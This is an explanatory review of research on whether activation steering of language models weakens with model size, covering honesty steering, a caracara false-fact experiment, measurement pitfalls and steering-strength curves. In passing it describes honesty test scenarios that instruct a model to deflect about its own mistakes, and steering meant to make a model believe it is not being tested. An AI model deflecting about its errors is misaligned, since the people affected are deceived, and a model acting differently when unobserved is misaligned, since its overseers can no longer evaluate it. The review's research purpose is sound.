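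Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, refined the technique by making the push depend on how untruthful each activation already looks. For one attention head with activation $a$, the change is

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\big(1 - p(a) + \beta\big)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $p(a)$ is a probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how truthful the activation is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers tune. The lower the probe's estimate, the larger the push. The full method also groups the questions by type of error and uses a separate vector for each group. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it raised the share of true answers from 24.0% to 58.0%, and the combined score for truth and informativeness from 23.1% to 42.3%.

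When steered, larger models gave answers such as "I have no comments" more often, and their informativeness score fell. Wang and colleagues concluded that such methods "do not scale effectively beyond 7B" and noted that the developers of the original technique had posted similar results. They give no figures for this decline, but they do for a partial remedy, which was to put a few example questions and answers in the prompt and then steer as before. The scores below are percentages.

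| LLaMA size | True, examples only | True, examples and steering | Combined score, examples only | Combined score, examples and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 43.2 | 54.2 | 39.5 | 46.6 |
| 13 billion | 51.3 | 67.0 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| 33 billion | 52.0 | 65.2 | 42.8 | 49.6 |
| 65 billion | 58.1 | 72.3 | 48.8 | 50.4 |

With the examples in place, steering made answers more truthful at every size, by 11 points in the smallest model and 14 in the largest. The combined score rose by 7.1 points at 7 billion parameters but only 1.6 at 65 billion, and the gain varied irregularly in between. The combined score divided by the truth score roughly measures how informative the answers were. Steering lowered this ratio from 84% to 70% in the 65-billion-parameter model and from 91% to 86% in the 7-billion-parameter one. So the examples restored the gain in truthfulness but not most of the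 gain in useful answers.

This is weak evidence that larger models are harder to steer. The largest LLaMA moved further toward answers that count as true than the smallest did, but many of those answers contained no information. The benchmark may have encouraged this because it counts "I have no comment" as correct, so a vector built from correct and incorrect answers can point partly toward evasion. On the multiple-choice version, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own, the gains were small at every size and did not shrink steadily as the models grew: 1.6, 4.0, 3.7 and 1.8 points on one of the two scores.

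Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, later steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 toward honesty. Each test scenario told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions. A user affected by the mistake then asked about it. The researchers recorded in advance what an honest answer had to disclose, so an evasive answer that left this out counted as dishonest.

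They compared plain addition, which pushes every token equally, with methods that act only on tokens that look dishonest. One of these measures each activation's component $\rho$ along the honesty direction $\hat v$ and compares it with a threshold $m$. If $\rho$ is below the threshold, the method moves the component to a target value $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m, \qquad h' = h \quad \text{otherwise}$$

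All the methods raised honesty, to between about 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, while another model rated the coherence of the answers at 87 to 89. Plain addition reduced general ability the most and made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues also recovered much of the lost honesty in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. The study tested only one size from each of two families, so it can't show a trend with size, but it shows that honesty steering can work in a model larger than any LLaMA that Wang and colleagues tested.

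### Turning a caracara into an owl

The 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* claims more broadly that steering by adding a single vector may soon stop working on capable models. Its author asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to test how easily Gemma 3 models of different sizes could be steered into answering "What type of bird is a caracara?" incorrectly. The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at the last word of "The caracara is an owl" and "The caracara is a hawk".

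At each steering strength, the author measured how often responses contained the wrong answer, "owl", and how well the model scored on five simple Python coding questions. Steering counted as viable at strengths where the model produced "owl" and could still code. The range of viable strengths was widest in the smaller models, and the larger ones had none because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author then tested a geography question (Sydney against Canberra) and a planet question (Venus against Mercury) on the three smaller models only. The range again narrowed as the models grew, although the planet question was easier than the other two.

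Weak steering does nothing because the model recovers, and strong steering damages the model's abilities. The post therefore argues that if the range between the two keeps narrowing as models improve, eventually no steering strength will work. The author chose a false fact as a stand-in for making a model believe it is not being tested, which is one of the uses safety researchers have in mind for steering.

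The experiment is small, and some of its details could have produced the result. With five coding questions, one extra failure lowers the score by 20 points. Counting responses that contain "owl" would include a response that says a caracara is not an owl. The caracara vector is noisy because it came from a single pair of sentences. Both answers in that pair were wrong, so the vector contrasts "owl" with "hawk" and never with "falcon", the word it had to displace. A small model may also not know what a caracara is, which would leave the vector little to overcome. The largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters, so the test stops well short of the models Ali and colleagues used. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a broader test of the same kind. It takes 150 questions from a benchmark of factual knowledge, pairs each right answer with a plausible wrong one, and builds vectors of matched length.

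The author was surprised at how badly steering worked and raised several doubts, including about their own skill at steering. They favoured the explanation that pushing a model toward one specific false fact is an unusually hard use of steering. They expected a vague inference, such as whether the current conversation is a test, to be easier to shift than a clear, known fact. That would explain why steering worked poorly overall, but the author still worried that it worked worse in the larger Gemma models than in the smaller ones.

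### Why a known fact might resist

The author attributes that difference mostly to factual recall. In this account, larger models have stronger machinery for recalling facts, and it runs across more layers, so a disturbance at one layer does less to the answer. The argument can be put in a rough formula. Suppose a researcher adds the vector at layer $L$, where the model already favours "falcon" over "owl" by a margin $g$, and each later layer $l$ adds a further amount $r_l$ to that margin. The answer changes only if

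$$\alpha k > g + \sum_{l > L} r_l$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $k$ is how much the vector favours "owl" per unit of strength. The researcher can't raise $\alpha$ beyond the point where the output becomes incoherent. A larger model with better recall of the fact starts with a larger $g$ and has more layers contributing to the sum. If the right-hand side grows with size faster than the largest tolerable push, the usable range of $\alpha$ narrows and finally disappears. Larger models may also correct for the vector, but this argument requires only ordinary recall.

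The formula suggests that steering near the top of the model should meet less resistance, since fewer layers are left to add to the margin. The tool-calling experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues fit this, since they steered at the last layer and found that larger models needed weaker pushes. All eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters switched tools reliably at strengths between 0.5 and 1. Most smaller models needed more, and the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 did not respond at any strength. But choosing a tool differs from recalling a fact, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the task.

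The formula also suggests that the problem should be smaller for behaviours that do not contradict anything the model knows. Some evidence suggests that knowledge is a special case. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 toward 50 behaviours and compared the results with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, which requires knowing about them, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They used only one model size, and they tested whether steering can supply knowledge, while the caracara test measured whether it can override knowledge. Still, if steering handles knowledge poorly even at 8 billion parameters, a test built on a false fact probably overstates how hard it is to steer a larger model's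 manner or attitude.

### Better methods and more tuning

Several commenters objected that the experiments in the post used only the simplest form of steering. One suggested adding the vector at more layers and asking more varied questions. Another argued that larger models may arrange their activations in more complicated shapes, so that moving them in a straight line produces activations the model normally never has. If so, a better vector or a curved path might work.

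The advice about layers has support from models with up to 14 billion parameters. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used a benchmark that asks a model for its belief in a neutral setting and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. They compared steering at a single layer with steering at all layers, where the strength at layer $\ell$ follows a bell curve around a central layer $\mu$ with width $\sigma$:

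$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Steering at one layer made two Qwen 2.5 models less honest. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 27.0 to 24.4, and the 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 23.4 to 20.9. When the researchers spread the steering across layers in a bell curve, the scores rose to 33.9 and 30.1, almost 7 points above each unsteered model. Testing only single-layer steering would have suggested that neither model could be made more honest. However, spreading did worse in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where the single layer reached 40.7 and the bell curve 32.9.

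Another commenter, who was developing AntiPaSTO, a steering method that uses training to find changes to the model's weights, reported no clear barrier in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. However, the paper, *AntiPaSTO* (2026), reports that larger models were harder to steer with default settings. After the researchers searched for better settings, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 43.9 on their main measure, 2.5 times what prompting achieved, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B never scored above 9.4. They conclude that the apparent effect of size probably came from how much effort they had put into tuning each model.

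The post's author agreed that better methods deserve a proper test, but replied that anyone relying on steering as a safeguard would have to keep finding and tuning new methods as models grow. The AntiPaSTO results give this argument some support. If a small model responds to default settings and a larger one responds only after a search for better settings, the larger model is harder to steer in practice, even if both reach the same peak effect.

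## The case that the trend comes from how steering is measured

*AntiPaSTO* showed that a larger model can look hard to steer until someone searches for better settings. This raises doubt about every comparison of model sizes, because each one requires choosing a layer, a steering strength and a way to score the output. A choice that happens to suit small models or large ones will create a trend even if size makes no difference.

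Wu and colleagues set out to show that this can happen. They steered 17 open models toward concepts such as Paris, starting with a simple recipe that ignores these problems. The effect rose steadily across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After they corrected the recipe, they could no longer detect a rise. Their results show how easily a size trend can appear. But they produced this trend deliberately and did not rerun anyone else's experiment, so the results don't establish that the rises in the Pythia and tool-calling studies, or the decline in Llama 2, appeared in this way.

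### The same strength is a different push in each model

The simple recipe works as in CAA: it multiplies a difference between average activations, $d$, by a raw strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the residual stream $h$. The length of $d$ depends on how far apart those averages lie in a given model, and the length of $h$ also differs between models. What matters for a comparison is the ratio of the two lengths, or relative strength:

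$$\text{relative strength} = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert d\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio of the added vector's length to the residual stream's length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across the Qwen3 models. The same setting therefore pushed 2.25 times as hard, relative to the residual stream, in the model with the highest ratio as in the model with the lowest, and a researcher who saw a bigger effect there could easily attribute it to the model rather than to the stronger push.

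To remove the difference, Wu and colleagues first shrink $d$ to a length of 1, which gives $\hat d = d/\lVert d\rVert$. They then multiply it by the length of the stream and by a chosen fraction $c$:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d$$

Because $\hat d$ has length 1, the added vector has length $c\lVert h\rVert$. Dividing by $\lVert h\rVert$ leaves $c$, so the researcher sets the relative strength directly in every model. The two recipes add the same vector when $\alpha = c\lVert h\rVert/\lVert d\rVert$, so a relative strength of 20% requires a raw strength of about 1.67 in the first model above and 0.74 in the second.

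The ratio varied across the Qwen3 models with no clear relation to their size. Using raw units would therefore add scatter to the results more than a trend with size. But most size comparisons cover only a few models, and with three or five points, scatter can look like a rise or a decline. Wu and colleagues make this point about the steering literature, including the decline that Ali and colleagues reported.

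Using relative strength helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. As the paper acknowledges, later layers can respond strongly to one vector and hardly at all to another of the same length, so equal relative strength may not produce equal effects.

### Correcting the recipe

The experiment used 24 concepts in 12 matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, Einstein and Shakespeare, or freedom and justice. To build the Paris direction, the researchers recorded the residual stream on a handful of English and Chinese sentences, some that named the city and others that only described it, as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". They then subtracted the average residual stream for ten neutral sentences.

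To score the result, they gave the model six neutral openings, such as "My favourite ... is", and measured how much steering raised the probability of Paris words (Paris, France, Eiffel, French) relative to Tokyo words:

$$\text{effect} = \big[\log p(T) - \log p(C)\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\log p(T) - \log p(C)\big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

$T$ stands for the target's words and $C$ for the control's. A vector that only makes the model more likely to talk about cities raises both terms, so the subtraction cancels the increase.

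The corrected recipe then runs as follows:

1. Scale every push to the length of the residual stream, as above.
2. Try 15 operating points, which combine three layers (40%, 60% and 80% of the way up the model) with five relative strengths from 0.25 to 4.
3. Pick the operating point with the largest average effect on three quarters of the concepts, and score it on the remaining quarter. Repeat this four times, so that every concept is held out once.
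4. Check each concept's direction in three ways. The Paris direction must favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. The share of concepts that meet all three conditions is the *pass rate*.
5. Recompute the results many times on random resamples of the concepts, a method called bootstrapping, to get a margin of error.

The third step guards against a common source of inflated results. When researchers try 15 settings and report the best one on the same examples, part of its lead is luck. When Wu and colleagues looked for single neurons that respond to one concept, the best neurons separated their concept from others by about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to find them. On new examples this fell to about 2, and several of them did no better than neurons matched to made-up concepts.

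The same luck affects studies that try every layer and report the peak. This gives 80 chances of a high number in an 80-layer model and 32 in a 32-layer model, which favours the larger one. This bias can't explain the decline Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2 when they searched every layer, because it would inflate the larger models' results more.

### What remained of the rise

The table shows the five Qwen3 models under a fixed operating point that the researchers chose by hand (two thirds of the way up, at a relative strength of 1) and under the held-out choice.

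| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed operating point | Pass rate, held-out choice | Average effect, held-out choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14 billion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

At the fixed operating point, steering appears to collapse as models grow. The pass rates there are all multiples of one eighth, so they probably come from the eight concepts in the researchers' initial test, where a single concept moves the rate by 12.5 percentage points. With the held-out choice, the pass rate stays between 0.71 and 1.00, with no steady trend.

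Across the whole series, the average effect grew by 0.31 with each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, so Wu and colleagues detected no trend, but this doesn't show that steerability stays constant. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, a slope at the top of the interval would produce a total rise of about 3.3, roughly a third of the smallest model's effect. The researchers estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of 0.3.

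Even this interval is probably too narrow. The bootstrap resampled concepts but kept the same five models, so it accounts for chance in which concepts the researchers chose but not in how each separately trained model turned out. Chance differences between models may be large, since the effect falls from 17.2 to 6.9 between two neighbouring sizes. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, but its interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3, which would suggest that five models provide very little evidence about the effect of size.

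All five models did best at the layer 80% of the way up, so the hand-picked layer was too low for all of them. An error that is the same at every size should not produce a trend by itself. But 80% was the highest layer tested, so the best layer may have been higher still in some models. The best steering strength differed more between models.

### Which choice produced the rise

Wu and colleagues tested whether raw units alone explain the trend and found that they do not. Unlike the corrected recipe, the original used raw units and one fixed operating point, and it scored each answer by the probability of the target word's first token, without subtracting a control word's score.

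Four versions of the experiment combined raw or relative units with a fixed or held-out operating point. All four used the 24 concepts and the score that subtracts the control, and none showed a significant trend. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22 per doubling, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. With relative units and a held-out operating point, it was +0.31, with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05. The second interval is much wider than the one in the main analysis because this test used only three openings per concept.

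They conclude that the rise needed all three choices together and that correcting any one of them removes it. The test fully supports this only for the score. Every version already used the corrected score, so none shows the effect of fixing the units or the operating point while still counting first tokens. "Removes" is also too strong, because the interval stops at −0.02 and so only just includes zero, and the estimated slope is not much smaller than the fully corrected one.

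The choice of score could matter a great deal. As with refusal in Llama 2, the change in probability depends on where a model starts, and a word that starts near 0% barely moves. If larger models give the target word a higher probability before steering, they will seem to respond more. Wu and colleagues point to an earlier debate over abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew. Some of those jumps disappeared when researchers switched metrics.

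Their audit also included a measurement that avoids most of these choices because it involves no steering. They trained a linear probe to read the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from the residual stream. It recovered both in all 17 models, explaining between 43% and 68% of the variation. At 0.6 billion parameters it explained 53% for latitude and 67% for longitude, compared with 58% and 45% at 72 billion. For geography, at least, reading a concept did not get steadily easier with size.

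### From 24 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues also steered five larger models. The effect was 5.5 in Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B, 4.9 in Qwen3 32B, 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B and 7.1 in Qwen2.5 72B. Each interval lay entirely above zero, so steering toward a concept still works at about 70 billion parameters. The study did not include today's frontier models.

It is tempting to compare these effects with those of smaller models from the same families:

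| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 13.1 | 32 billion | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 11.0 | 70 billion | 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8 billion | 7.0 | 24 billion | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 21.0 | 27 billion | 22.9 |

The steering effect declines in three of the four families, and in two of them it falls by more than half. Adding the 32-billion model to the regression on the Qwen3 averages would change the slope from about +0.3 to −0.7 per doubling. But the researchers searched only two layers and three strengths (0.5, 1 and 2) in the larger models, compared with three layers and five strengths from 0.25 to 4 in the smaller ones. They also found that the effect usually peaks at low to intermediate strengths. If a larger model responds best at 0.25, the smaller search would miss its peak and report a lower effect for a reason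 unrelated to size. They therefore claim only that steering has some effect in the larger models, and draw no conclusion about the trend.

The researchers also compressed the larger models to fit them into memory, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits. In Qwen3 32B, they got similar effects with 8-bit weights and with the 16-bit format they used for smaller models (4.9 and 4.3). They report no such check for the 4-bit format, which some of the largest models needed.

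A more basic limit at every model size is that the score rises when Paris words become more likely, even if the text no longer makes sense. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short story with the Paris direction added. At a relative strength of 0.2, the story moved fluently to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, it became "Parisian Parisian Parisian". If the example and the main experiment use the same scale for strength, as the paper's notation implies, then all but the lowest setting in the main search were stronger than the one that broke this story, and so was every setting for the larger models. The paper says the range that keeps text fluent depends on the concept, so text steered with other directions may stay fluent at higher strengths. Still, a significant effect here shows only that steering shifted word probabilities, which is less than most users of steering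 want.

### Little room left to improve

Some trends come from the test and would remain even if every model were steered equally strongly. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly cannot gain much from steering, however well it responds. This *ceiling effect* may have shrunk the gains in refusal among the larger Llama 2 models. It is clearer with a method built to improve test scores.

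In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) change at most 100 individual numbers in a model's activations, whereas CAA adds a vector of thousands of numbers. They look for numbers that are consistently higher or lower when the model reads a correct answer than when it reads a wrong one, then scale those numbers up or down. They tested the method on questions about cause and effect (COPA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), and sentences with an ambiguous reference (WinoGrande).

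The table compares Llama 2 7B Chat with Llama 3.3 70B. The last column divides the gain by the number of points the model had left to gain:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100 - \text{before}}$$

| Test | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 7 billion | 70.8 | 82.8 | 12.0 | 41% |
| COPA | 70 billion | 98.6 | 99.2 | 0.6 | 43% |
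| BoolQ | 7 billion | 70.5 | 75.6 | 5.1 | 17% |
| BoolQ | 70 billion | 89.5 | 90.7 | 1.1 | 11% |
| WinoGrande | 7 billion | 50.9 | 53.3 | 2.4 | 5% |
| WinoGrande | 70 billion | 78.1 | 80.0 | 1.8 | 8% |

The smaller model gains more points on all three tests, and 20 times as many on COPA. Steering removes a slightly larger share of errors from the larger model than from the smaller one on COPA and WinoGrande, but a smaller share on BoolQ. COPA has 500 questions, so the larger model got 7 wrong before steering and 4 afterwards. A change of three questions is too small to show much about steerability by either measure.

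The opposite problem occurs at the low end. The 7-billion-parameter model's 50.9% on WinoGrande is close to guessing, since each question has two options. Steering can only strengthen something the model already represents, and a model that can't do the task may have little to strengthen. A test that is too hard for the small model and too easy for the large one will make some middle size look the most steerable.

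A ceiling on scores doesn't explain every case, though. Feng and colleagues raised the COPA score of Gemma 2 9B from 77.4% to 97.6% with the version of their method that steers the MLPs, while Gemma 2 27B went only from 86.0% to 89.8%. The larger model gained less than 4 of the 14 points available to it. It may really be harder to steer, or the search for good settings may have worked better on the smaller model.

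A score based on log-probabilities, like the one Wu and colleagues used, is not capped at 100%, which may be the best reason to prefer it when models differ a lot in ability.

### Differences between behaviours and families

Comparisons between model sizes also depend on which concepts researchers steer. In Qwen3 8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people, 14.6 for cities, 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstract ideas. The gap between objects and abstract ideas is about nine times the rise that the slope of +0.31 implies between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. If a comparison used mostly objects for one model and mostly abstract ideas for another, that difference would outweigh any effect of model size.

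Researchers normally use the same behaviours for every model, which avoids the worst of this problem. But a comparison based on one behaviour, such as refusal, might not hold for others. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours ranked similarly by steerability in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. When they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the rank correlation between the two models fell from 0.77 to 0.59, so the agreement partly depends on the prompt.

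That correlation compares only the order of the behaviours in the two models, so it doesn't measure how strongly either model responds. If every behaviour were twice as steerable in the larger model, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Tan and colleagues therefore show that the choice of behaviour matters a great deal, but they leave the effect of size open. Their two models also differ in architecture and training data, and they applied raw steering strengths to both.

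The researchers also found that the answer format can distort results. Each question had two options, and they randomized which letter stood for the behaviour so that the vector would not simply learn to prefer "A". Models were still easier to steer toward the behaviour when a particular letter stood for it, and generally when the answer was "Yes" rather than "No". In some datasets, this explained much of the variation between inputs. Comparing model sizes on such questions would partly measure how models of different sizes handle the answer format.

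The effect of steering varies at least as much between model families as between behaviours. Among the models of 8 or 9 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested, it ranged from 7.0 in Ministral to 21.0 in Gemma 2. At about 4 billion parameters, Phi-3.5-mini scored 29.4 and Qwen3 scored 6.9. Some of this gap may exist because the Phi model had been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen3 model had not.

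*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. It tests three methods, which do not include CAA. One of them, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with the one it would make from an earlier layer, and favours words that became more likely in between. DoLa's developers had reported large gains on TruthfulQA, but only for the first LLaMA family.

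Da Silva and colleagues traced part of that gain to a scoring error. The original score added up numbers for each token of an answer without first converting them to probabilities. Those numbers were all positive, so longer answers scored higher. Adding 20 to every token's number, with no steering, raised one TruthfulQA measure for LLaMA 7B from 0.41 to 0.62, close to the 0.64 that DoLa's developers had reported. DoLa reached 0.52 when scored correctly.

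On the benchmark's simplest measure, which checks whether the model's top choice is the true answer, DoLa raised the scores of two of the ten models tested, LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The other eight scores stayed the same or fell slightly. LLaMA 7B rose from 0.26 to 0.32 while Llama 2 7B stayed at 0.29, so the two families differ even at the same size. Comparing only LLaMA 7B with Llama 2 70B, which fell from 0.37 to 0.34, would make DoLa seem less effective on larger models.

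The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A model shown five pairs of English and French words can usually work out that it should translate the next word. Researchers make a *function vector* by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over such examples, then add it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. A *task vector* is the residual stream from a prompt with examples, which replaces the residual stream of a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation, and compared the results with the model's accuracy when it had five examples.

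With default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task. After a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, they did so in 52%. Much of the apparent difference in steerability therefore came from how well the default settings happened to fit. Task vectors reached the 90% mark in 35% of combinations. These figures are optimistic, because they use the best setting for each combination without any held-out data, and the search again covered more settings in deeper models.

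Even so, Da Silva and colleagues compared the models by number of layers, number of attention heads, width and several other features, and found no discernible pattern in where the methods failed. Instruction training had no consistent effect either, helping function vectors on average and hurting task vectors. The researchers compared the models by inspection, without a statistical model that could separate size from model family, so they could have missed a moderate trend.

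Task vectors are one exception that favours larger models. They worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, while results among smaller models were more erratic. But software changes prevented the researchers from running task vectors on Gemma 2. Function vectors worked especially badly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the seven models leave out the large model that seemed most likely to fail.

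## Whether the usable range of steering strength widens or narrows

The usable range of steering strength lies between strengths too weak to matter and strengths that break the output. The caracara test on Gemma 3 suggested that this range narrows as models grow. If it widened, a researcher could choose the strength roughly and still succeed.

### Too little, enough, too much

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped this range with 1.4 million steered answers. They steered three small models (1.7, 2 and 3 billion parameters) toward 150 concepts on the same 50 prompts, using up to 45 strengths. Another model labelled each answer as under-steered if it lacked the concept, successful if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt, or over-steered if it no longer answered coherently. For the prompt "What is machine learning?" and the concept of using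 emojis, an under-steered answer is a plain definition, a successful one is a definition with emojis, and an over-steered one is a row of emojis.

As steering strength rose, under-steered answers became steadily less common and over-steered ones steadily more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. It was never high. With vectors built from the difference between two averages, as in CAA, it was 16% to 22% overall, depending on the model. Surface features such as emojis and punctuation did worst, at 9% to 12%.

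The position and width of the curve differed a lot between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts. Some concepts went from no effect to broken text within a small band of strengths, while others changed gradually. The useful strengths also differed between models. With the weights of a linear probe as the steering vector, Llama 3.2 3B needed strengths more than 20 times smaller than the other two models did. Part of this gap probably comes from the length of the vectors, which the researchers did not standardize. The three models are too close in size to show a trend with size, but the results show that a strength that works well for one model can work badly for another.

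### Why there is an upper limit

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of these curves for a simplified language model. They assume that each word belongs to one concept and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Steering with strength $\alpha$ then changes the probability of each possible next word $z$ as follows:

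$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $p(z)$ is the word's probability without steering. $M(z)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the word is after text that shows the concept than after text that does not. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a researcher steers toward sadness and the model can choose between three words. "Fine" has an $M$ of 0, "sad" has 1 and "despair" has 2. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

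| Strength | "fine" | "sad" | "despair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "sad" rises and then falls, because "despair" fits the concept better and eventually displaces every other word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of nearly every word rises and falls this way, and that unrelated words peak at lower strengths than the concept's words do. Between those peaks, the concept's words are becoming more likely and the model still has many words to choose from. At higher strengths, only a few words remain likely, and the text starts to repeat them.

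They also worked out how quickly the damage grows. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text, and for small strengths its increase is approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,V\alpha^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of $M$ among the words the model would ordinarily expect next, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly doubles the change in the concept's probability but quadruples the damage. This is why weak steering can be nearly free and why it does not stay that way. In a real transformer, the damage levels off at very high strengths, because the model rescales the residual stream before it predicts a word. Once the added vector is much longer than everything else in the stream, the output depends only on the vector and no longer on the prompt.

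Tests on eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly matched these predictions. However, the share of answers that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shape instead of an inverted U, rising and then staying high, because the judge model counted any related word, even in nonsense. The curve comes back down only when the score penalizes broken text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rated the concept, instruction following and fluency separately in Qwen 2.5 7B. As strength increased, the concept rating tended to rise while the other two fell, so the combined score peaked at moderate strengths.

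The theory does not include model size. If larger models have cleaner directions, a steering vector should shift fewer unrelated words, so $V$ would be smaller and damage would build up more slowly. But the simplified model has no layers above the point of steering, which is where resistance would occur in a real model.

### Llama 3 at two sizes

Hao and colleagues compare the ranges most directly. They built CAA vectors from two-choice questions about personality traits, political bias and behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking, then used them to steer the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct. They searched for the best layer at strengths of 1 and −1, chose layer 15 in the smaller model and layer 29 in the larger, and then tried strengths from −10 to 10 at those layers.

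Steering helped up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger, and the peak benefit was the same in both. Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally scaled version of the smaller one's.

An invented pair of curves shows what such a stretch does to a comparison. Let the effect in percentage points be

$$E(\alpha) = 20\,\frac{\alpha}{s}\,e^{\,1-\alpha/s}$$

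which peaks at 20 points when the strength $\alpha$ equals $s$. Set $s$ to 2 for the smaller model and 6 for the larger.

| Strength | Effect in smaller model | Effect in larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 |
| 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 17 |

The two models have the same peak, but a study that used a strength of 1 would make the larger one look half as steerable, and a study that used 6 would make it look more than twice as steerable.

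Because of this stretch, whether the larger model's range is wider depends on how width is measured. If an effect of at least 10 points counts as useful, the range runs from about 0.5 to 5.4 in the smaller model and from about 1.4 to 16 in the larger. The larger model's range is three times as wide in raw units. But in both models the top of the range is about 11.5 times the bottom, so a researcher searching for the right strength by doubling it each time would need about the same number of tries in either.

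The stretch may only reflect a difference in units, because Hao and colleagues did not report relative strength. They list its effect as a question for future work.

Their second piece of evidence is that coherence fell much faster in the smaller model as steering strength rose. They measured this on 540 questions written by DeepSeek R1, which were unlike those used to build the vectors. The larger model stayed fluent under stronger steering, but steering made no obvious difference to the behaviour on these questions at either size, and strengths that don't change the behaviour are not part of the usable range.

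A stretch in the units of steering strength would affect the coherence and behaviour curves in the same way, so the two results may have a single cause.

### The knowledge test that points the other way

The table gives the average change in MMLU score that Hao and colleagues found at a strength of 2, for vectors built from different numbers of examples.

| Examples used for the vector | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) |
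|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

The larger model did worse at all ten sample sizes tested, including the four left out here. This conflicts with the claim that larger models resist damage from steering, and a difference in units makes the conflict worse. If the larger model's curve is the smaller one's stretched threefold, a strength of 2 in the larger model corresponds to only about 0.7 in the smaller one, so it should have done less damage.

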